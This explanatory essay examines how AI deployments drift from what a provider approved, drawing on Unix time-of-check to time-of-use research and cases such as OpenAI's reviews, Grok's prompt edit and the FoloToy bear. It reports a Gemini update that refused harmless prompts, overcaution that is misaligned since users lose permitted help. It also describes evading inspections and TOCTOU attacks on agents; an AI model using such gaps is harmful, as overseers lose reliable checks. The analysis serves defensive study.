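# How reviewed AI deployments change after approval, and what it takes to keep the approval valid

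## What is reviewed before an AI product launches

Many AI products involve two companies. The provider runs an AI model and sells access to it, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send text to the model and receive text back. The integrator builds a product on that model, such as a customer-service assistant or a tutoring program. Users deal with the integrator and may never learn which company provides the model.

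The model is only part of the product those users see. The integrator writes a system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any user writes. It may also connect tools, such as web search or a customer database. It adds safeguards, which are measures outside the model's training that limit harm. Examples include a content filter, an age check, or a staff member who reads answers before they are sent. The integrator also decides who may sign up. These choices and the model version make up the deployment configuration, which is everything that determines how the product behaves and for whom.

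Some providers check the deployment configuration before they give an integrator access or let it launch. If the deployment passes this onboarding review, the provider approves it, and the provider, the integrator and the integrator's customers all rely on that approval. But the integrator can rewrite its prompt or admit new users the next day, and the provider can change the model, so the product in use may no longer match the one that was approved.

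### A study-help chatbot

In a hypothetical example, a small company builds a chatbot that helps university students with their coursework. It tells the model's provider that its users are adults with university accounts. It submits a system prompt that limits the model to study questions, and it demonstrates a content filter that screens every answer for sexual material and encouragement of self-harm. The provider approves the product.

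In week 3 the company rewrites the system prompt because students complain that the chatbot refuses to answer too many questions. In month 2 it switches off the content filter to save money. In month 5 schools sign up, and 13-year-olds become users.

Each step has a business reason, and quite possibly a different person made each decision. The steps also interact. Every user was still an adult when the filter was turned off, so the risk may have looked tolerable. Whoever signed the contracts with the schools may not have known there had ever been a filter.

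### What a safety case assumes about deployments

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Much of the harm from a model depends on products that other companies run, so a provider writing a safety case for a model has to assume facts about those products, such as "users are adults" or "a content filter is on".

A safety case can depend heavily on an assumption of this kind. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the model behind the study-help chatbot gives a harmful answer to 1 in 1,000 risky questions, and that the filter stops 9 in 10 of those answers. Students then see a harmful answer to 1 in 10,000 risky questions. With the filter off, the rate rises tenfold to 1 in 1,000, although the model hasn't changed and every test result in the safety case is still accurate.

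The assumption about age was made earlier in the argument, when somebody decided which answers count as harmful. A frank answer about alcohol or fasting may be acceptable for a student of 20 but not for a child of 13. Once the schools join, the figure of 1 in 1,000 is based on a definition of harm that doesn't suit the younger users.

An onboarding review gives the provider evidence for these assumptions through statements on a form, a demonstration and perhaps some test conversations. All of this evidence describes the product on the day of the review. To rely on it in month 5, the provider must also assume that nothing relevant has changed since, which the review cannot show because it took place earlier. The review may make some changes less likely, since a company that has promised in writing to keep its filter has a reason to keep it. But that promise is weaker evidence about the product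 in month 5 than an inspection at that time.

### OpenAI's review of GPT-3 applications

OpenAI opened its API in June 2020 to a limited group of customers, who built applications on its language model GPT-3. In the API's first years, every application had to pass a strict "production review" before it could go live. Reviewers asked whether OpenAI supported the use case, how open-ended and risky the application was, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and who the end users were.

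OpenAI explained the review by contrasting API access with the release of its earlier model GPT-2. A developer can do little about people who use a published model for disinformation. Through an API, OpenAI could admit only approved customers and uses, and could cut them off later. It paid particular attention to open-endedness, because a product that turns any prompt into large amounts of text is easy to misuse. It recommended constraints such as a human in the loop, limits on who may use the product, content filters, length limits, active monitoring and topic restrictions. An integrator can remove most of these without changing the model.

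The review covered even small launches. Packt's *Going live*, a chapter of a book on GPT-3, explains that an application counted as live once more than five people, including colleagues, received its outputs, and that a developer who launched without approval could lose access without warning. In a forum thread started by a developer called Cents, another developer described a program that used GPT-3 only behind the scenes, to pick out musicians' names from public comments. OpenAI replied that this also counted as going live. By March 2021, more than 300 applications were using the model, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021).

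OpenAI asked applicants to fill in a Pre-Launch Review Request, describe their use case in no more than five lines, and provide a short video of the product responding to several inputs, at least one of them irrelevant or inappropriate. Applicants also gave the maximum length of inputs and outputs, the kinds of users they had (such as businesses, research labs or academics), and the terms of any free trial. They listed their measures against misuse, such as rate limits, content filters, human checks, monitoring and notices that a machine had written the text. They did not have to share all their prompts, and a few illustrative examples were enough. In *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, a developer, jkane, asked how much technical detail to provide. An OpenAI employee answered that a high-level summary should be fine and that the review existed mainly to ensure the safety of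 products built with the API.

A file like this would have documented the study-help company's adult users and filter fairly well, but perhaps only part of its system prompt. A reviewer who compared the running product with the file after week 3 might not have been able to tell that the prompt was new.

OpenAI judged applications against its use-case guidelines. Developers quoted some of the wording on chatbots in *Safety guidance*, another forum thread. OpenAI approved chatbots for social conversation only occasionally, and then with "extremely strong controls" on topics and types of response. The developer who started the thread had noticed that the guidelines did not mention children. In reply, OpenAI recommended content and toxicity filters and age-appropriate material. On this evidence, reviewers would have had no written rule about the 13-year-olds who arrived in month 5. The company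 had also already switched off filtering, the first safeguard OpenAI suggested for such users.

New features seem to have required a new review. OpenAI advised applicants to keep a copy of their answers in case they submitted "another feature request in the future", and it asked those with several features to make clear which answers applied to which feature. It is unclear from the form whether editing a prompt, removing a filter or adding a new group of users also required a new request.

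OpenAI also changed the standard. According to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026), it amended the guidelines in February, March, August and November 2021, so an application approved that January was reviewed under guidelines that then changed four times that year. Among other things, the amendments clarified that OpenAI would not permit generators of tweets and Instagram posts, added detailed requirements for case-by-case approvals, and covered code generation.

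On 18 November 2021, OpenAI removed the waiting list for its API, so developers in supported countries could sign up and start experimenting immediately (OpenAI, 2021). It said progress on safeguards had made this possible, including models that followed instructions better and a free content filter. OpenAI continued to review products before launch. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), it added that it had become more confident in its ability to detect and respond to misuse.

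That essay also gives evidence of how much a reviewer can foresee. OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3, some in ways it had not anticipated or had not expected to be common, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It had also limited the length of outputs because it was concerned about long disinformation articles, but then found in a pilot study that the limits had little effect on policy violations. Applicants had to declare output length, among other things, on the review form.

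OpenAI then replaced review with monitoring in two steps. First, it let developers launch as soon as they submitted a shorter App Registration form, provided that their product complied with policy and sent end-user IDs, codes that distinguish a product's users from one another. The changelog dates the end of the mandatory wait to 25 October 2022. On 9 November 2022, OpenAI dropped registration altogether and said it would look for violations using both automated and manual methods.

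### Who faces a review in 2026

An integrator with an ordinary product now rarely needs prior approval from OpenAI. Under the usage policies in force from 20 November 2026, OpenAI requires approval for national-security, intelligence and law-enforcement uses, and for services that give third parties direct access to its models. It also reviews plugins before they enter the ChatGPT directory, according to its *Upload and submit your plugin*. The rule on third-party access does not cover an application that only uses a model to power its own features, so the study-help chatbot could launch without a review, subject to general rules such as the ban on exposing minors to age-inappropriate content. The example assumes a provider that still works as OpenAI did in 2021.

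OpenAI can also exempt particular partners from some of its restrictions after reviewing the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. These exemptions "apply only to the approved partner, use, and conditions". In principle, a partner that stops meeting one of the conditions is no longer exempt, but enforcing this depends on someone noticing the change.

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. In 2024, its *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service* required every customer to register and attest to all their use cases. Customers could use the service only for those use cases and had to submit a separate form to add another. Microsoft could also require them to verify their information again. The rules on later changes covered only the use case, so they probably didn't apply to a rewritten system prompt.

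By 2026 Microsoft had dropped registration for most customers, but still required it for certain "Limited Access" models and for customers who want to modify guardrails (its newer name for content filters) or abuse monitoring. Any customer can adjust how severe content must be before the guardrails act, but needs approval to turn them partly or fully off. Only customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply. On Azure, the study-help company would have needed permission to switch off Microsoft's filter in month 2. This rule would not have stopped it from switching off a filter bought elsewhere. For versions of its content-safety software that run without a cloud connection, Microsoft limits customers to the use case they chose at registration and may ask them to verify it again.

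Providers still conduct fuller reviews when they relax safeguards for vetted customers. They do this in cybersecurity, for example, because a defender testing whether a flaw is exploitable does much the same work as an attacker. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a programme in which the company may ask about an applicant's identity, organisation, security capabilities, planned defensive work and the account it will use. Customers may use the access only internally, not in products for others.

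Under the programme's terms as they stood in August 2026, a customer had to notify OpenAI of any material change to the answers on its intake form. The next sentence of the contract was stricter, making it a material breach not to report in writing that any answer had changed or was no longer complete and accurate. A customer can comply only if somebody there remembers what the form contained. By late November 2026 the application page had become OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, and applicants had to be willing to answer further questions before and after they received access.

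Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides its vetted customers into three tiers. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), all applicants verify their identity and describe their security work. Organisations also supply their legal name, address and registration number, and attest to security controls such as multi-factor authentication. Penetration testers, who look for weaknesses by attacking systems with the owner's permission, need further proof, such as an industry accreditation. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the highest tier. The programme loosens only the cybersecurity safeguards, and those for research biology stay on in every tier.

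Anthropic's rules on later changes depend on what changes:

| Change after approval | What the customer must do |
|---|---|
| More people need access | No new application. An administrator adds them, up to any limit for the tier; in the two upper tiers they must belong to the team named in the application. |
| The customer adds a cloud account | Link it to the same Anthropic organisation. No new application. |
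| Another Anthropic organisation within the company wants access | Apply again from that organisation. |
| The customer wants a higher tier | Apply for it, and keep the present tier in the meantime. |
| The customer wants to serve its own clients | Apply separately for each service or product. |

The last row concerns integrators. Anthropic accepts applications for services in which the customer's staff operate the model, and for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. In late 2026 it did not yet accept applications for products whose users can prompt the model, such as chatbots.

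Anthropic enforces some of these conditions with software. If a customer in one of the two upper tiers exceeds its seat limit in Anthropic's developer console, every workspace loses the special access until the customer is back within the limit, and a workspace with the wrong access-key settings stays inactive. It is harder for software to enforce the account of what the team does with the model, which the applicant writes and cannot edit after submission. To catch later misuse, Anthropic retains customers' data for monitoring by default and reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access if it sees policy violations.

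## The time-of-check to time-of-use flaw in computer security

Computer security researchers have dealt with outdated checks since the 1970s. A program checks that something is safe, but that thing changes before the program acts on the result. Researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw, or TOCTTOU in many older papers. The best-studied examples involve files on Unix and operating systems modelled on it, such as Linux.

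### How a program opens the wrong file

Unix lets each user read or change only certain files, but some programs need wider powers than the person running them. *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (Borisov, Johnson and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of a printing program. It has to write to a print queue that ordinary users cannot touch, so it runs with the administrator's powers, which let it open every file. It should print only files that its user is allowed to read, but the program's success in opening a file doesn't show whether the user has permission to read it.

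Since 1979 Unix has had a system call, `access`, for this purpose. (A system call is a request from a program to the operating system.) `access` takes the name of a file and reports whether the person who started the program may use it. If so, the program opens the file with a second call, `open`. Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, show how this can go wrong:

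1. A user tells a privileged program to save some data in `/tmp/X`, a file that belongs to the user.
2. The program calls `access` with that name. The system finds the user's own file and reports that the user may write to it.
3. The user deletes the file and makes `/tmp/X` a second name for the system's password file.
4. The program calls `open` with the same name. The system follows the name to the password file and opens it, because the program has the administrator's powers.
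5. The program writes the user's data into the password file.

Both calls gave correct results at the time, but the program wrongly assumed that `/tmp/X` still referred to the same file. Several versions of xterm, a common terminal program, had this flaw in the feature that saved a session to a file. The mail program binmail had a similar flaw. It checked that a mailbox was an ordinary file before adding a letter to it, but a user could replace the mailbox with a link to the password file just after the check.

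Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, trace the problem to the operating system, which guarantees that each call runs as one indivisible step but lets other programs run between calls.

### The conditions for the flaw

The flaw requires a check, a later use that relies on the check, a reference whose target can change between the two, and someone able to change it. Bishop and Dilger group these into two conditions. The "programming condition" holds if the program makes two calls with an interval between them, and the second depends on the first. The "environmental condition" holds if an untrusted user can interfere during that interval. If `/tmp/X` had been in a directory that only the administrator could alter, the same program would have been safe.

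This makes the flaw hard to find by reading a program. Bishop and Dilger wrote a tool that searched source code for suspicious pairs of calls and ran it on sendmail, a mail program that attackers had exploited before. It reported 24 possible intervals. They examined these by hand and found that only five met the programming condition. Whether anyone could exploit those five depended on how a site had set up its directories.

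The risk depends largely on whether a program refers to a file by path name or by file descriptor. Each time a program uses a path name such as `/usr/spool/mail/bishop`, the system looks it up again, one directory after another, so anyone who can alter one of those directories can change where the path leads. A file descriptor is a number that the system gives a program when it opens a file. It continues to refer to that file even if someone later points the path name at a different one.

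A file's contents can also change while its name stays the same. Wei and Pu tested about 130 Linux utilities for *TOCTTOU Vulnerabilities in UNIX-Style File Systems* (2005) and found such a case in rpm, which installs software. It wrote a temporary script that any user could edit, then ran it with the administrator's powers. The interval between the two steps lasted about five milliseconds, or about 4% of the program's running time. Even so, an average of 85% of attacks succeeded, partly because rpm gave up the processor during the interval, which let the attacking program run. Some edits worked even after the script had started running, because the system read it line by line.

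Attacks on the text editor vi succeeded about 8 times in 100 when the file was 500 kilobytes, although the measured interval was roughly as long as rpm's. The length of an interval is therefore a poor guide to the risk, which also depends on whether anyone gets the chance to act during it.

The study-help chatbot meets all the conditions because its provider relies on a past review of the product, and the company changes the prompt and filter after that review without changing the product's name.

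### From mainframes to Unix

The idea predates `access`. McPhee's *Operating System Integrity in OS/VS2* (1974) classified integrity problems in an IBM mainframe system. Dean and Hu cite it for the TOCTOU problem, as do Borisov and colleagues. According to Bishop and Dilger, two American research projects on operating-system security, which reported in 1976 and 1978, treated the problem as a kind of timing flaw.

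Unix developers learned about the weakness of `access` largely by word of mouth. Dean and Hu looked for an early written description and asked for any citation from between 1979 and 1992, though several veterans remembered the problem as common knowledge in the late 1980s. By 2004 the manuals for FreeBSD and Mac OS X warned programmers never to use the call, even for its apparent purpose.

The flaw persisted despite warnings. Wei and Pu counted 20 public security advisories about it between 2000 and 2004, and in 11 of them an attacker could gain administrator privileges. They also identified 224 pairs of Linux file calls that could produce it. Many of these pairs contain no explicit check. For example, a program may create a file and then change its permissions without checking that the name still refers to the file it created.

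### Ways to repair it

One repair is to refer to the object directly instead of by name. Once a program has opened a file, it can do everything else through the file descriptor. Sendmail's developers used this method to fix a flaw that Bishop and Dilger had reported, replacing a call that set the permissions of a named file with one that set the permissions of a file already open. However, a descriptor doesn't protect the file's contents from being changed, so it would not have helped rpm. Contents can be protected by working on a private copy. IBM's *z/OS System Integrity* (2003), which is training material on mainframe security, has a system program copy the data that a caller supplies and work only on the copy.

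Another fix is to combine the check and the use into a single step. A privileged program can start a helper that permanently gives up the special privileges and tries to open the file as the ordinary user. The operating system then checks permission as it opens the file, and the helper passes the open file back. Borisov and colleagues found that this took 135 microseconds on a Linux machine, compared with 3 for the unsafe pair of calls. The same principle applies to memory. According to IBM's material, a system program should access a caller's memory with the caller's own access key, since the protection on that memory "may have changed between check and use".

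Locking prevents changes between the check and the use. Wei and Pu excluded a list of Linux directories from their search because ordinary users cannot alter anything in them. An ordinary file lock is weaker because it protects one file but not the path to it. QuickSilver, a research operating system, offered more thorough protection by letting a program group several file operations into one transaction. Any lock also delays people who have good reasons to make a change.

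A system can also check again at the moment of use. RaceGuard, a modification to the core of the operating system, records when a program has looked for a file and found none. If a file with that name has appeared by the time the program tries to open it, the attempt fails. The operating system has to make this comparison as part of opening the file, because a program that repeats its own check beforehand leaves a new gap between that check and the opening.

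The remaining option is to let the change happen, detect it and undo the damage. Bishop and Dilger suggested searching system logs for moments when both of their conditions held, then checking other logs to see whether anyone had exploited them. Wei and Pu's monitoring tools found previously unknown flaws, but in one test on 33 programs, 75% of the reports were false. Adjustments reduced this to 27%. Restoring a damaged password file from a backup does not undo the disclosure if an intruder has already read it.

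### Repeated checks and how they failed

These repairs need support from the operating system, and in 2004 that support differed between versions of Unix. Dean and Hu therefore asked whether a program could protect itself by checking several times.

They first proved that repeated checks can't give certainty. An attacker who can always act in time puts a permitted file under the name just before each check and a forbidden file there just after it. Every check then succeeds, and every call to `open` reaches the same forbidden file, so repeating them reveals no inconsistency. The proof applies whenever nobody can check a thing and take hold of it in one step.

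Attackers don't always act in time. Dean and Hu's attack on the ordinary pair of calls succeeded 14 times in a million attempts on a single-processor FreeBSD machine, and 117,573 times on a Sun computer with two processors. Dean and Hu proposed that a program repeat the check and the opening for *k* further rounds, confirming each time that it has opened the same file as before. An attacker would then have to switch files at the right moment at least 2*k* + 1 times. If each switch works with probability *p*, independently of the others, the attack succeeds with a probability of about *p*^(2*k*+1). With seven extra rounds, the attacker needs 15 successful switches. If each has a 1 in 10 chance, the attack succeeds about once in 10^15 attempts.

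Dean and Hu knew that an attacker who synchronised exactly with the program would invalidate this calculation, so they added random delays. They then tested the defence on a program they had deliberately made easy to attack. The attack's success rate fell from almost 100% with no extra rounds to about 0.5% with five.

A year later Borisov and colleagues broke the defence. With the recommended seven rounds, their attack succeeded in 92 of 100 trials on FreeBSD, 98 on Linux and all 100 on Solaris. The operating system left a visible trace whenever the program began to look up a file name, and they slowed each lookup enough to notice the trace and switch files before the next step. Random delays made no difference, because the attacker waited for the next trace instead of guessing when each check would happen. The chance of winning each race was now close to 1, so the chance of winning all 15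 was almost as high.

They also attacked a stronger version, in which the program chose at random whether to check or open next. The attack still worked because the attacker could tell which operation was in progress. With 100 rounds, it succeeded in 19 to 88 of 100 trials, depending on the operating system. On Linux, 100 rounds of the original defence took almost three times as long as the helper method, which has no gap to exploit.

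In an AI deployment, an integrator that wants to deceive the provider can switch its filter on just for an inspection if it knows the date or can recognise the provider's test accounts. More inspections of the same kind would add little. Unannounced inspections also fail if the integrator can spot them early enough to switch the filter on.

### The same flaw in AI agents

Since 2025 researchers have studied TOCTOU flaws in AI agents, in which a language model carries out tasks by using tools to read files, visit web pages or run commands. An agent may check a file in one step and act on what it found several steps later. *Mind the Gap* is the first study of the problem in such agents, according to its abstract, which Schneier (2025) reproduced in *Time-of-Check Time-of-Use Attacks Against LLMs*. *Mind the Gap* presents a set of 66 realistic tasks and tests three countermeasures: rewriting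 the user's request, monitoring whether the checked material has changed, and fusing tools to close the gap between steps. For example, "see if the record is available, then update it" is rewritten as an instruction to update the record only if it is valid at that moment.

The measures reduced the attack window by 95%, but all three together reduced the rate of the flaw in the agents' completed runs only from 12% to 8%. Automated detection was at most 25% accurate.

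*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers on agent security. One of them found the flaw in ten open-source agents that operate a web browser, because a page can change between the agent planning an action and taking it. Rashidi also sees a broader pattern in the literature, in which authorisation is "checked once and trusted forever". An agent may keep a permission after finishing the subtask that required it. A program may examine a tool's description when it first connects and trust the tool from then on, and a user's single approval of a plugin may never expire. These cases are more like an onboarding review than the Unix example is, because the approval has no natural end.

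Some proposed remedies are also familiar from Unix. One system withdraws a permission as soon as the subtask ends. Another groups an agent's actions into units it can reverse, and its developers reported that every reversal in their own evaluation succeeded. Rashidi warns that researchers usually test such defences against attacks they designed themselves. Other researchers tested lists of forbidden commands from real projects and found that between 69% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

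### Where the comparison with deployments breaks down

The most obvious difference is the length of the interval between check and use. In rpm it lasted five milliseconds, whereas the study-help company was still relying on its approval in month 5. Nobody has to win a race to change a prompt in that time. The change also lasts longer, since an attacker on Unix needs the wrong file in place for only a single call, while a chatbot without a filter keeps answering students every day. The important measure for a deployment is therefore its exposure time, the time it runs in a materially changed state before anyone detects and corrects the change. But the longer interval also leaves time for further inspections and makes it practical to give an approval an estimated lifetime.

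Most changes to deployments are innocent. Computing accidents can also happen without an attacker. In October 2025, a race condition caused an Amazon Web Services system to apply outdated network settings, which led to a major outage. But the research on Unix files mostly assumes an adversary. Bishop and Dilger divide users into trusted and untrusted, and by their definition a trusted user never makes a safe file unsafe. They conclude that anyone who does should not have been trusted. A provider can't treat integrators this way, since an honest company may remove a safeguard without realising that the approval depended on it.

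Honest mistakes are easier to catch in one respect, because a company that switched off its filter to save money has no reason to switch it back on for an inspection. Even a predictable check would probably find the change. The provider can also ask companies to report changes. But locking the whole configuration would do more harm than it does on Unix, because it would also block useful changes, such as a rewrite of an overcautious prompt.

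Finally, the provider also checked who would use the product, and users are harder to recheck than files or prompts. An operating system can determine exactly whether two names lead to the same file. A provider could compare two prompts word for word, although it would still have to judge whether a difference affected safety. It has no equivalent test for whether the users are still the university students it approved. It cannot hold on to those students as a program holds a file open, and the 13-year-olds may send questions that look much like theirs. The provider has to rely on sign-up records, age checks or the integrator's word, all of which can also go out of date.

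## What changes after a review, and who changes it

Five parts of a deployment configuration can change after an onboarding review: the system prompt, the safeguards, the tools and the data they retrieve, the users, and the model version. Drift is any difference between the running configuration and the reviewed one, whether or not anyone intended it. The integrator controls most of these parts, and the provider controls the model. Each can usually change its parts without the other's help, and often without the other noticing.

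### The system prompt

An integrator can change a system prompt by editing its text, and the new version takes effect with the next request. The provider receives the prompt with every request, so it could detect the change. But it would need a copy of the approved text for comparison, which it may not have. In 2021, for example, OpenAI's reviewers accepted a few sample prompts. The provider would also have to distinguish edits from routine variation, because many programs fill in parts of the prompt for each user.

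Open-source projects show how developers edit prompts, since anyone can read the history of their code. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) started with 61,448 prompts from 20,598 Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. It excluded very short and non-English prompts, then kept only projects with at least 50 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity), ten contributors and six months of activity. This left 1,568 projects, and 243 of them contained a total of 1,262 changed prompts. Developers often altered several things at once, so the study counted 1,463 distinct changes in those prompts.

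About 30% of the changes added something, such as a new instruction or example. Another 25% altered the meaning of existing text, 17% reworded it without altering the meaning, and 9% removed something. Most of the rest corrected spelling or tidied the layout.

Only two of the changes developers made to particular components of a prompt were to the statement of the model's main task. About 60% were to the more specific instructions and constraints on how the model should do the task. A rule that limits a chatbot to study questions would probably belong in this group. Developers removed such an instruction or constraint about 75 times. A product's rules can therefore change while its stated purpose stays the same, and a reviewer who saw only a summary of the product would miss this. Tafreshipour and colleagues did not classify changes by their effect on safety, so it is unclear how many would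 have mattered to a review.

Most prompt edits were part of ordinary product work. About 60% of the commits (saved sets of changes to a program) that edited a prompt added a feature, 19% fixed a bug and 15% reorganised code. These shares are rough because a language model sorted the commits, using a method similar to one with a reported accuracy of 51%.

The developers kept poor written records. Only 204 of 931 commit messages (21.9%) mentioned that a prompt had changed, and 142 of those used only a general phrase such as "Update prompts". The other 62, about 7% of the total, gave some detail. The project's history still has the old and new text, but if a provider asked a company with these habits what it had changed since its review, someone would have to compare the versions to answer accurately.

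Most developers also could not easily have tested what an edit did. Tafreshipour and colleagues tried to run prompts from before and after a change in 101 projects with documented changes, but found suitable test cases or example inputs in only seven. In four of the seven, the model's answers changed as the developer had intended. In two they did not change, and in one they changed in a way the developer had not asked for. The researchers also confirmed 15 edits that introduced a contradiction, such as adding "Keep it short!" to a prompt that already asked for chapters of a meaningful length.

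All these projects are open-source Python programs, and a company with paying customers may keep better records. The study also gives no rate of change over time. Affected projects had about five changed prompts on average, but the projects differ in age, so the average doesn't show how soon a reviewed prompt is likely to be out of date.

A company can have a review process for prompts and still fail to enforce it. In the early hours of 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of xAI's chatbot, Grok, on the social network X. Grok then began making statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI already required a review of prompt changes, but whoever made this one bypassed it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept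 talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

This was drift by xAI's own standard, although, as far as the published accounts show, no outside body had reviewed Grok's prompt. Users noticed quickly because Grok's replies were odd and public, and The Decoder (2025) dates xAI's explanation to 16 May. A subtler edit to a product used in private conversations could have lasted much longer. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources. After the May incident, it promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, stop employees from changing them without a review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for problems its automated systems missed.

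### Safeguards

Many of an integrator's safeguards run on its own computers, so the provider sees the question and the model's answer but not what the integrator does with that answer before a user reads it. When the study-help company in the running example switches off its content filter, the traffic reaching the provider looks the same as before. To find out, the provider would have to test the finished product or ask the company. Some safeguards can also weaken without anyone changing a setting. If one employee checks answers before students see them and the number of students triples, that employee has a third as much time for each answer.

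Providers also run their own safeguards, such as filters on their servers, and can change them at any time. The integrator may not notice, because the only visible sign is that some answers are different. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine model providers disclose about changes after launch and found that only two specifically flag changes that affect safety in their public release notes.

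An integrator can also lose a provider's safeguard by moving to another seller of the same model. As Abraham and Bucknall note, OpenAI's own API has no default content filter like the one on Microsoft's Azure. A company that moved from Azure to OpenAI to save money might not realize that it had also lost the filter.

Google may have changed the safeguards on its Gemini app in August 2026. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) describes an update released around 26 August, whose release notes mentioned only "the latest advances from our models". Users then complained that the app refused harmless creative writing. One said it treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a security risk. The app's rating in Google's store fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars in the reviews that followed.

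The evidence for this case is weak. The AI Downside is a blog that collects criticisms of AI, and its account of the update rests largely on user reports. It also cites a test in which the filters blocked harmless work and missed explicit images, but the tester posted those results on 9 August, before the update. Gemini is also Google's own consumer app, so there was no integrator whose approval could have become outdated. If the complaints are accurate, though, they show that drift can make a product stricter, which could cause trouble for an integrator too. A tutoring service that starts refusing biology questions may loosen its own system prompt, as the study-help company did in week 3, and the looser prompt would remain if the provider later corrected its filter.

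### Tools and retrieved data

An integrator chooses which tools to connect, but other people often control what those tools return. Tafreshipour and colleagues reproduce a prompt from the open-source project pyspark-ai that includes a list of Google search results and instructs the model to pick a link to a reputable website with the right data set. The project's developers can leave this prompt unchanged for years while the search results keep changing. Google can alter how it ranks pages, and the owner of any listed page can rewrite it.

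Even the reviewed version is hard to identify. Many prompts in the study contained gaps that the program filled while running, with a user's words, a database entry or a reply from another service. The researchers often couldn't reconstruct the full prompt without examples from the project. A provider's reviewer would have the same difficulty with an integrator's code.

A provider can notice a new tool more easily than a missing filter. The integrator usually describes its tools to the model in each request, so a new tool would appear in the provider's traffic. A change inside an existing tool is harder to see. The company that operates the tool can change what it does without changing its name, and Rashidi's survey of agent security found that programs may check a tool's description only when they first connect to it. The product may then behave differently even though neither the provider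 nor the integrator has changed anything.

Suppose the study-help company adds web search in month 3. A student who asks about fasting might now receive advice from a diet forum, which the reviewed chatbot could not have looked up. A reviewer could assess the decision to add the search tool, but not every page the tool might later return. When data is meant to change, a review can at most approve its source and the rules on who may add to it.

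### The users

The integrator sets the sign-up rules, but a product's users can change without it deciding anything. A university student may share a password with a younger sibling, or a video may make a product for adults popular at schools. The integrator may learn about the change from sales records or complaints. The provider sees mainly the text of conversations, and even the user IDs that OpenAI asked for in 2022 didn't show users' ages.

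A provider that never asked who would use a product has nothing to compare the current users with. In March 2026 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published *Not for Kids. Found in Toys.* The report identified more than 20 toys that used OpenAI's technology, according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. The group also tested how developers sign up with five providers. Landymore's *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked about the intended use and whether the product was for minors.

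The testers then built a chatbot simulating an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. They also found at least five toys whose sellers claimed to use Google's Gemini models, although Google forbids developers to use them in products for minors. In reply, OpenAI said it runs classifiers, programs that sort content automatically, to help keep its services from harming minors. RJ Cross, who co-wrote the report, said she would at least want such companies to have a list of everyone planning to make a product for children.

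PIRG had begun this work in 2025 by testing four toys. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) note in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* that companies market AI toys for ages 3 to 12 but largely build them on the same technology as chatbots for adults. One of the four was Kumma, a talking teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. The testers found that it would talk at length about sex and explain how to find and light matches. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o model, according to The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills*.

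OpenAI suspended FoloToy after PIRG published its findings (NPR, 2025). OpenAI told Fox Business that its rules on minors applied to every developer using its API and that "we monitor and enforce them" (*Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*). In this case, PIRG, an outside group, found the problem before OpenAI did, using a toy bought from a shop.

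The published accounts do not mention any review of Kumma by OpenAI before the bear went on sale, and OpenAI had stopped requiring one in 2022. Kumma was a children's toy from the start, so it seems never to have complied with OpenAI's rules, rather than to have drifted out of compliance. A single question about its intended users might have helped, but checking for changes would not have, because there was no approved version to compare the bear with.

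FoloToy's later changes bear more directly on drift. Futurism reported that the company suspended sales of all its products for what it told PIRG was a "company-wide, end-to-end safety audit". According to Fox News, it then put Kumma back on sale and said it had added safeguards and better filters. But the model inside may also have changed. AFP found a statement on FoloToy's website that the bear now ran on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Landymore reports that FoloToy still claimed to offer OpenAI's GPT-5.1, while OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked.

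Landymore suggests that FoloToy may have made a false claim, opened a new account under another name, or used one of the models that OpenAI publishes for anyone to run. None of these explanations is confirmed. It is also unclear which model the audit covered. If FoloToy audited the bear with one model and sold it with another, parents who relied on the audit were relying on a check of a different product.

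### The model version

The provider controls the model and can replace it without any action by the integrator. Whether this happens depends partly on the name the integrator's program uses to request the model. A snapshot is a fixed, identifiable version of a model, while an alias is a stable name that can point to different snapshots over time. The provider may therefore switch an integrator that uses an alias to a new model.

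In an earlier case, a supplier replaced the technology behind a product that others had tested. The product was Tessa, a chatbot for people at risk of eating disorders. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, funded Tessa's development and offered the chatbot on its website, and a company called Cass ran it. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a clinical psychologist who helped lead the team that built Tessa, told NPR (2023) that the team had given it only prewritten responses because they thought AI was not ready for these patients.

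Researchers tested that version in a six-month clinical trial before Tessa officially appeared on NEDA's website in February 2022, according to Futurism. Later that year, NEDA says, Cass updated all its products with generative AI, which writes new answers instead of choosing from a list. Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, told NPR this was part of a "systems upgrade". NEDA's chief executive said Cass made the change without NEDA's knowledge or approval. In a statement to Cheddar, NEDA said its arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming". Rauws has defended his company's decisions.

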